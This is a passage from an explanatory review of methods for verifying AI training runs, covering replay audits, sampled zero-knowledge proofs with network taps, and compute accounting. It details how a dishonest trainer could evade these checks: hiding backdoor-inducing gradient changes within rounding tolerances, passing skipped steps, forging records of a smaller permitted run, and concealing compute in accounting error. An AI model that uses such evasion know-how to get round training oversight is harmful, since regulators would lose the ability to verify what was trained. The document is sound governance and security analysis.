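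An honest provider's results will differ slightly from the committee's because different chips round differently, so the committee needs a limit on how much difference to accept. *OVIG* sets this limit by measurement before the provider starts. Somebody trains honestly for a short time, repeats the same segments on different types of chip and records the largest differences. The committee then accepts differences up to three times as large as those. The experiments used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD.

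*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. Equally large changes in the weights can affect the model very differently, and the gradient reflects some of that. The committee replays a segment, then computes the gradient on the same batch twice, once with its own final weights and once with the provider's. It sorts the differences between the two gradients by size and checks them at 23 points, from the smallest 1 percent to the very largest, so that a provider can't hide a large change to a few weights behind a small average.

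The experiments covered a language model with four billion weights (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5). In most tests the provider trained only a small part of the model, such as 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. It altered 200 of 1,000 segments in one of four ways:

- It left out one of the ten parts of a batch.
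- It reused an old gradient.
- It calculated with 16-bit numbers instead of the declared 32-bit ones.
- It changed some of the input, such as one word-piece in a text or 10 percent of the pixels in an image.

The boundary separated every altered segment from the honest ones, and the altered gradients typically exceeded it by a factor of several hundred or more. But the committee can only detect alterations in the segments it opens. If it opens 5 percent of them, a provider who alters one segment escapes 95 percent of the time.

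Checking 5 percent of a million-step run with a committee of five added 14.3 percent to the computing. With 2,000 steps per segment, the provider had to store 46 gigabytes of checkpoints. Saving one after every step would have taken about 90 terabytes. An alternative method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh removes the differences between chips by recording how each number was rounded. By *OVIG*'s calculation, this method would add almost five times as much computing and need more than 1,000 times as much storage.

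The payment rule has to make honesty the better choice even though the committee checks so little. Let R be the provider's reward and L the deposit it loses if a segment fails. Let p be the probability that the audit catches it cheating and η the probability that the audit wrongly rejects an honest provider. If cheating saves S in computing and brings a private benefit V when it succeeds, honesty pays better when

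(p − η)(R + L) > S + (1 − p)V.

Suppose the reward is $120, p is 5 percent, η is 0.5 percent, and the provider could save $20 by skipping work. If V is zero, R + L must exceed 20/0.045, or about $444, so a deposit of $325 is enough. But if a hidden backdoor were worth $1 million to the provider, the deposit would have to be about $21 million. In the test case, *OVIG* calculates a deposit of $493 for auditing 5 percent of the segments and $2,436 for auditing 1 percent. Deposits of this size can deter a provider who wants to save on GPU time, but not one who is paid well to plant a backdoor.

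Honest providers also risk losing the deposit, because one wrongly rejected segment is enough. When the researchers applied a boundary measured on one dataset to another, it wrongly rejected up to 1.1 percent of honest segments. At that rate, an honest provider would fail an audit of 25 segments about a quarter of the time. Aumann and Lindell's definition allows false accusations only with negligible probability, so the boundary has to fit the run closely before a regulator can treat a failed replay as proof of cheating.

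### How much a tolerance lets through

Any boundary that allows honest differences also allows deliberate changes of the same size. Earlier replay schemes measured a single distance between the developer's weights and the verifier's. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that many different sets of weights can lie within such a distance. If rounding shifts each of a million weights by 0.00001, the total distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts, is 0.01. A developer who shifts only one weight, by 0.01, produces the same distance, although that weight has moved 1,000 times as far as rounding would move it.

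*OVIG* tested this with a provider who knows the boundary. At each step, the provider adds a little of a second gradient that pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and makes this addition as large as the check allows. The targets were 100 examples on which the model only narrowly preferred the correct answer. With no check, the attack changed 86 percent of the answers for Qwen3-4B and all of them for the two classifiers. The table gives the success rate when the verifier checks a single distance:

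| Steps per segment | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 10 | 4% | 5% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

Differences between honest runs accumulate over a longer segment, so the tolerance has to grow, which lets an attacker change more without being detected. With *OVIG*'s boundary, the attack failed at all of these lengths. The provider could still add the second gradient, but for Qwen3-4B with one-step segments, only at about a millionth of its full strength.

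That is strong evidence against this particular attack, which ran for 100 steps, but it does not rule out a cleverer attack or one that builds up a small effect over a much longer run. *OVIG* also leaves out attacks on the optimizer state. Choi and colleagues concede that their own protocol could miss a backdoor inserted through small changes to the weights or a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

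A poorly chosen tolerance can let through much cruder cheating. Nguyen and colleagues calculate the error by dividing the distance between the two results by the distance the weights moved during the replay, so a trainer who did nothing gets an error of 1. On their image classifier, rounding differences were so large that the accepted error ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one run, the verifier selected a segment in which the trainer had done only 35 of the 50 steps. The segment passed because its error was 0.58 and the limit was 0.65.

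### What a matching replay leaves open

A verifier who re-runs the declared code can confirm that it produces the recorded result, but the code may not be ordinary training. Baker and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to update the weights with a gradient but instead copies in finished weights hidden in the data, so every replay would match the record. They therefore want the verifier to establish both that the declared computation produces the recorded checkpoints and that it is infeasible to produce such a record without doing the declared training. Replaying the computation between randomly chosen neighbouring checkpoints can test the first requirement, but the second takes additional checks.

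One of their countermeasures is to require a fixed structure for the code. The developer submits separate functions for the model's predictions and error, for the gradient, and for the update rule. The verifier connects these functions itself and runs each in isolation, so the update rule receives only gradients, not the data. The verifier can also replace the developer's gradient function with its own and limit the update rule to a short program. Most of the remaining opportunities for trickery are then in the function that computes the model's predictions, so the verifier can concentrate on inspecting that function.

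Baker and colleagues also suggest having an AI model read the code and data for anything suspicious, tracing a sample of the data to its source, and checking that the model being trained improves at a plausible rate. Random starting weights and a random data order also make it harder to prepare a false run in advance. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of checks would be enough, and researchers have tested only a few of them.

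Replay also gives no evidence about a second model that the developer never declared. To address this, Shavit proposes that chips save a hash of the weights in their memory at random moments. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that accounts for every hash they found. The sampling works as it does for segments. For an organisation with 100,000 chips, Shavit estimates that about 770 inspections a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Other proposals use compute accounting, and Cankaya and colleagues suggest comparing declared work with a record of the data centre's traffic.

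### Who sees the data and weights

Anyone who replays a segment needs the training examples, the code, the optimizer state and a full copy of the weights. One checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as valuable as the finished model. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this disclosure, and joint training on shares avoids all of it except the code. In *OVIG*, the committee sees everything, and the task's starting model and data are public. This may be acceptable for a customer who adapts an open model with public data, but no frontier developer would agree to it, least of all if the verifier were a foreign government.

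Choi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the verifier receives only hashes, and the data and weights go to a computer cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could divide control of such a cluster. The verifier supplies, guards and operates the machines, so it can rely on the results. The developer controls all outside communication, supervises the operators and checks people when they leave, so it can be confident that nobody takes the weights. The audit's result can be short, such as a list of the segments that failed, which makes it easier to limit what leaves the building.

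Choosing the verifier's chips is harder. They must closely reproduce the developer's results, so the obvious choice is the same model. But if a Chinese regulator audits an American developer, those chips may come from an American manufacturer that could have built in a hidden function. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the developer's code to run on the verifier's own chips and comparing the results, which would require tolerating larger differences. The verifier could also simulate the developer's chips in software, but an expert they interviewed estimated the overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for tiny samples.

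The cluster would also have to be large. If a developer trains on 100,000 GPUs for 100 days, replaying one percent of the run takes 1,000 similar GPUs another 100 days. Choi and colleagues suggest that a verifier with less hardware could ask the developer to repeat a chosen segment on its own machines and save more checkpoints. The verifier would then replay only part of that segment. However, each extra round of sampling makes the verifier more likely to miss a single altered step.

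Scher and Thiergart say every party must be confident that such a facility will not leak anything about the work it repeats. They call this "a tall order" against well-resourced states and list mutually trusted data centres among the projects that governments would have to start early. Within one country, a regulator with legal powers and a secure building could begin replay audits much sooner.

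## A proposal for frontier-scale runs: commitments, network records and sampled proofs

A replay audit needs little computing but shows the verifier the weights and the data, while a zero-knowledge proof hides both but can take thousands of times as much computing as the training. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed combining the two in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. The auditor picks random parts of the run, as in a replay audit, but the developer repeats them on its own machines and sends back only a proof that the results match the record. The researchers project that this system, which nobody has built yet, would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights.

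### The record of the run

Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the dataset, the starting weights and a training specification. The specification describes one training step in machine-readable form, from the layer sizes to the order in which the GPUs add up numbers. It stays private, so the auditor can check the run against it without learning the model's architecture. In joint training on shares, by contrast, both sides must know the program.

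At every training step, the GPUs hash six large arrays of numbers in each layer, including the layer's inputs and outputs. Each array gets its own Merkle tree, and the developer publishes the root, the short string at the top. To reveal one number later, the developer shows it with the hashes that connect it to the root, about 30 for an array of a billion numbers. The published roots form a chain in which each entry depends on the one before, so the developer can't replace an old root without being detected.

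A frontier training run uses thousands of GPUs in many machines, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The auditor makes a separate record of these exchanges. It attaches network taps, which passively copy passing data, to the cables between machines and publishes hashes of the copies.

The auditor also commits to a random seed before training starts. After the run, the auditor signs the end of the developer's chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines what to check. By that time the developer can no longer change the record, and the auditor can't switch to a different seed.

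### From a random choice to an accepted proof

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use a small network split between two machines to illustrate a challenge. Machine 1 holds the first layer and sends its results to machine 2, which holds the second. Suppose the seed selects one output of the first layer at step 40,000.

1. The developer loads the stored weights for step 40,000 and repeats the step on its own GPUs, which gives it the numbers behind the published hashes.
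2. It gives a checking program the inputs to the selected output, say 1.5 and −2, and the matching weights, 0.5 and 0.25. The program confirms that these numbers belong to the published roots.
3. The program computes 1.5 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.25, rounding exactly as the GPU does, and confirms that the record has 0.25 in this position.
4. It applies the activation function ReLU, which leaves 0.25 unchanged, and compares this result with the record too.
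5. It confirms that the same 0.25 appears in the right place in the message that the tap copied on its way from machine 1 to machine 2.
6. The developer sends the auditor a proof that the program completed all these checks. The auditor verifies the proof in milliseconds and confirms that it refers to the published roots.

If the developer had committed to an output of 0.3, step 3 would fail and the developer would have no valid proof to send. The auditor never sees the inputs, the weights or the output. Gradients are also matrix products, so the program can check them in the same way.

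The checking program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, software that can prove that a program ran correctly on hidden inputs. The program is public and the same for every model. It only tests whether the selected numbers are consistent with each other and doesn't repeat the training step, which the GPUs do outside the proof.

The developer can answer a challenge only if it still has the weights for that step. At 405 billion weights, one copy takes 810 gigabytes, so the design keeps the last 100 steps, or 81 terabytes. Keeping all the steps of a 100,000-step run would take 81 petabytes. The alternatives are to recompute old steps from occasional checkpoints or to audit the run in sections, with a new seed for each. If the developer can't produce a selected number, the auditor has to reject the run, because drawing a replacement would let the developer hide any number by claiming to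 have lost it.

### Why the auditor needs an independent witness

Without the taps, all the evidence would come from the developer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that the developer could then publish hashes that are consistent with each other but describe a computation that never ran on the cluster. It could, for example, train a forbidden model on the cluster and produce the record of a smaller, permitted run elsewhere. The proofs about the permitted run would pass, but if taps were in place, the run's numbers would not match the traffic they copied.

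The tap therefore has much the same function as the honest party in SPDZ. If all the SPDZ parties collude, they can calculate a valid tag for any value, and a developer who controls the whole record can invent hashes that agree with one another. The honest party guards against this by holding a key share that the cheaters don't know, and the tap does so by keeping a record that the developer can't edit.

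However, a tap does much less than an honest party in SPDZ. The honest party holds a share of every number and takes part in every multiplication, so a changed value will almost certainly fail the tag check. The tap needs no share of the model and little computing, which is why the design might be affordable. But it only copies traffic between machines, so the auditor will find a false number inside a machine only if the sample leads to it.

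The formal analysis of the design also uses a secret key, but to protect privacy. The tap uses the key to compute a tag on each step's traffic. Unlike in Confidential-DPproof, the developer's side may know the key, but the auditor must not, because the auditor could use it to test guesses about the traffic. The key doesn't stop the developer from forging a tag. Preventing forgery depends on the auditor's physical control of the tap, and the analysis doesn't cover a developer who tampers with the device.

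Matching the traffic to the developer's hashes is an unsolved engineering problem. The software that moves data between GPUs splits arrays differently depending on its settings, and it often sends partial sums that don't match any array in the record. Developers would need a version of this software with a fixed, documented format.

The tap must also handle at least 400 gigabits per second. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a server's connections could fill a one-terabyte drive every ten seconds, so it has to hash or sample the data as they pass. Programmable network cards with certified software could do this sooner, but they would be easier to compromise than a device the auditor owns. Xia and colleagues found no published design for a network card that hashes a model's arrays in transit.

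### What 4,605 samples detect

In a large matrix product, the program recomputes 4,605 randomly chosen entries. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance that it finds none of them is at most 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. But if only one of a million entries is wrong, the chance of finding it is 4,605 in a million, or less than 0.5 percent.

Real matrices are larger. One of the products in each layer of the 405-billion-weight model has about 34 million entries, even for a batch of only 2,048 tokens. An auditor would find a single wrong entry in that product about once in 7,300 attempts. The many later numbers that a wrong entry changes don't help the auditor, because they are computed correctly from it and pass their own checks.

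Checking more samples would help, but the work grows in proportion to their number. To have a 99 percent chance of catching errors that affect one entry in a million, the program would have to check about 4.6 million entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how small a change could still be useful to an attacker.

The proposal calls for fewer samples from the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates each token to others in the text. Attention takes so much work to check that the plan is to sample only 500 of its outputs. If 1 percent of all attention outputs were wrong, the sample would have a 0.7 percent chance of missing every error, far above 10⁻²⁰.

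These figures apply only to arrays the auditor selects, and most steps are never checked. If the auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps and 1 percent of all steps are false, the chance of missing every false step is about 1 in 23,000. If only one step is false, the audit misses it 99 percent of the time. The paper states this limit and calls the audit "detection-grade".

### Freivalds' check and floating-point rounding

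For exact arithmetic, Freivalds' algorithm is a better test than sampling entries. It checks a claimed matrix product C = AB by drawing a random vector r and testing whether A(Br) = Cr.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (2, 5), Br is (40, 54), and multiplying this by A gives (148, 336). Cr is also (148, 336), so the check passes. If the developer claims 51 instead of 50, the last number of Cr becomes 341 and the check fails.

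The difference of 5 is the error, 1, multiplied by the random number 5. In arithmetic modulo a prime p, a false product passes with probability at most 1/p, even if only one entry is wrong. For two matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the test takes about 800 million multiplications instead of 4.4 trillion.

Freivalds' check is closely related to a MAC. A SPDZ cheater who changes a value by e has to change its tag by αe without knowing α, and a false matrix product passes Freivalds' check only if the random numbers in r happen to cancel its errors. In both cases, the cheater has to choose the error before learning the random number that multiplies it. SPDZ's batch check also combines the opened values with random coefficients, just as Freivalds' check combines the columns of C. But α has to stay secret while the parties use the tags, whereas r can become public once the developer has committed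 to C. Freivalds' check also tests whether a calculation is correct, while a tag on its own shows only that a number hasn't changed.

The check relies on A(Br) and (AB)r being equal, but floating-point rounding can make them differ. Suppose a processor keeps two significant digits and multiplies A = 1.4 by B = 1.6. The exact answer is 2.24, so it stores 2.2. With r = 3, (AB)r is 2.2 × 3 = 6.6. To compute A(Br), the processor first multiplies 1.6 by 3 to get 4.8, then 1.4 by 4.8 to get 6.72, which rounds to 6.7. The check therefore fails even though the processor worked correctly.

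Accepting small differences would create the same loophole as the tolerance in a replay audit. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, converting the numbers to exact integers would make each operation in the proof take about 121 times as much computation. The proof would still have to show that the GPU rounded correctly.

They see more promise in approximate sumcheck, a 2025 protocol by Bitan and co-authors. Ordinary sumcheck requires exact equality in every round, while the approximate version tolerates a limited error. To use it here, researchers would need commitments that remain secure when values match only approximately, and an error limit tight enough to distinguish rounding from cheating. If they succeeded, the largest part of the proof could require 10 to 100 times less computation.

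### Matching the GPU bit for bit

Until then, the program has to recompute each sampled entry with the GPU's own rounding. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. To prove one multiplication and addition, the system treats these parts as integers and checks the multiplication, the alignment of the two numbers, the addition and the rounding. This takes about 90 equations, so an entry that sums 16,384 products takes around 1.5 million. The developer can keep its usual number format, whereas nearly all earlier proofs of training required fixed-point numbers.

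The developer also has to make training exactly repeatable. GPUs normally add numbers in whatever order their parallel calculations finish, and the order affects the rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured how much a fixed order slows down the training of a seven-billion-weight model on eight GPUs. Each step took 1.6 percent longer with texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9 percent longer with 4,096 tokens and 8.2 percent longer with 8,192 tokens. Most of the delay comes from the attention mechanism.

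These tests left out tensor parallelism, a common method for large models in which several GPUs in one machine share each matrix product. The usual way of adding up their results isn't repeatable for large arrays, and the repeatable alternatives reduce transfer speed by 64 to 89 percent. Avoiding that slowdown would require new software.

Unlike replay on different chips, bit-for-bit matching leaves no tolerance for a cheater to exploit. But someone must design a separate set of equations for each type of chip. At reported failure rates, even an honest run of this size would suffer roughly 100 to 1,000 silent data corruptions, in which a chip produces a wrong number without warning. A cheater could try to pass off deliberate changes as such accidents, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to tell them apart.

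### Where the cost estimate comes from

The estimate assumes a $100 million training run for a model the size of Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024.

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a much smaller model |
| Hashing | 0.5–1.5% | Target for improved software, against 1.6–3.3% for a simpler version |
| Sampled proofs | 0.33% | Calculated from an assumed proving speed |
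| Storage | Under 0.1% | Calculated |

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues contrast their total with an estimate they attribute to Baker and colleagues, who put the overhead of existing proofs of training at about 500,000 times the original computation. The higher figure is for proving the training itself, while the lower one covers the developer's extra work plus proofs of a tiny sample.

By the proposal's own figures, 1,024 GPUs would take about seven hours to produce a proof that samples every layer for a batch of 2,048 tokens. The same GPUs could train on that batch in roughly a hundredth of a second. A proof covering every multiplication would take around seven years. The method is therefore slower per operation than the fixed-point systems, and it is practical only because the auditor checks a small sample of the multiplications.

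Even the seven-hour proof, which the paper calls a full-step challenge, may cover only a small part of a step. A run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 steps processes about 156 million tokens per step, or 76,000 batches of 2,048 tokens. The auditor would have to either sample from these batches too or accept a longer proof.

The 0.33 percent for proofs pays for 10 full-step challenges and about 10,600 smaller ones, most of which check a single operation. An auditor who wanted 500 to 1,000 full-step challenges would raise the bill to between $7 million and $14 million, or 7 to 14 percent of the training cost.

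Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for specially designed verification chips. The 36-month schedule depends on progress on 13 open problems. They consider the riskiest to be proving backpropagation, the method of working backwards from a model's error to its gradients.

The proposal understates earlier work. One passage says that nobody has proved backpropagation in zero knowledge for a model with at least a million weights. But zkDL, which *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reviews, did this for 10 million weights, and VeriDP did it for 11 million. The proposal mentions zkDL among earlier work.

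A later passage makes the narrower claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. This seems right. zkDL and VeriDP use fixed-point numbers, and Confidential-DPproof handles floating-point training only for a model without hidden layers. So backpropagation itself is not the obstacle. Nobody has yet tested whether a proof can match a GPU's gradients bit for bit in a large network, and the proposal would need a redesign if it can't.

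### Training that the design leaves out

The design covers the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, in which a small network called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised parts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses around 32 billion per token. For these models, the developer would also have to commit to the router's choices at every step and prove them correct. The choices also affect which machines exchange data, which makes the tap's record harder to interpret.

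Reinforcement learning poses the same difficulty here as in replay audits, because the training examples don't exist in advance. The developer could commit to the random seeds instead, and the proof would then have to show that the model produced the examples. If another model scores the answers, that model needs a verified training history too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can determine whether an answer is correct.

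The taps also can't observe traffic between GPUs inside the same machine, where tensor parallelism does most of its communication. Baker and colleagues say tapping these connections would require modifying proprietary hardware that carries terabytes per second. Runs spread over several data centres are another gap, because different organisations may control the links between them.

### Runs that nobody declared

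The developer can commit to a limit on total computation, with each step's proof updating a running total. This would suit rules such as the EU AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that regulators currently rely on developers' own figures. Random checks would easily catch large excesses within a declared run. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it had committed to, half the steps would use undeclared examples, and seven random checks would expose this with 99 percent probability.

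But the total includes only the declared run. Even a perfect proof about that run can't rule out other runs, so the verifier also has to account for the chips.

In data centres that the verifier knows about, taps could reveal traffic that belongs to no declared job. Baker and colleagues also propose sensors that measure power use and other physical signals. Undeclared work might show up as declared jobs running suspiciously slowly or chips drawing more power than those jobs need. Alternatively, each chip could sign a certificate for every job stating how long it took, and the certified times would have to add up to the hours the chips were running.

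Small errors in such accounts can hide large runs. If a developer has 100,000 chips and the verifier can account for their use to within 5 percent, the equivalent of 5,000 chips could go unaccounted for. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, 5,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about two months.

Power readings are also ambiguous. Ansari points out that they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study measures how often they would cause false alarms. Software that also uses other measurements has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who try to disguise their work.

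Hidden data centres require other methods. Baker and colleagues suggest tracking chips from factory to destruction and inspecting random samples to confirm their location and owner. This would be harder for chips already sold. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could provide independent evidence, because building and running a secret data centre takes many people.

Another approach builds verification into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This "guarantee processor" would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key, and the enclosure would erase the key if anyone tried to open it. By combining statements from many chips, a developer could show that nobody had ever used a given set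 of devices to train a model above a certain size. The same processors could also block prohibited training.

The guarantee would cover only chips with such an enclosure, so the verifier would still have to look for chips without one. It would also depend on the enclosure withstanding attacks by governments, since anyone who extracted the key could sign false statements. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in mechanisms of this kind, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. Current chips such as NVIDIA's H100 count their operations, but these counters are meant for debugging and offer little protection against an owner who wants to falsify the counts.
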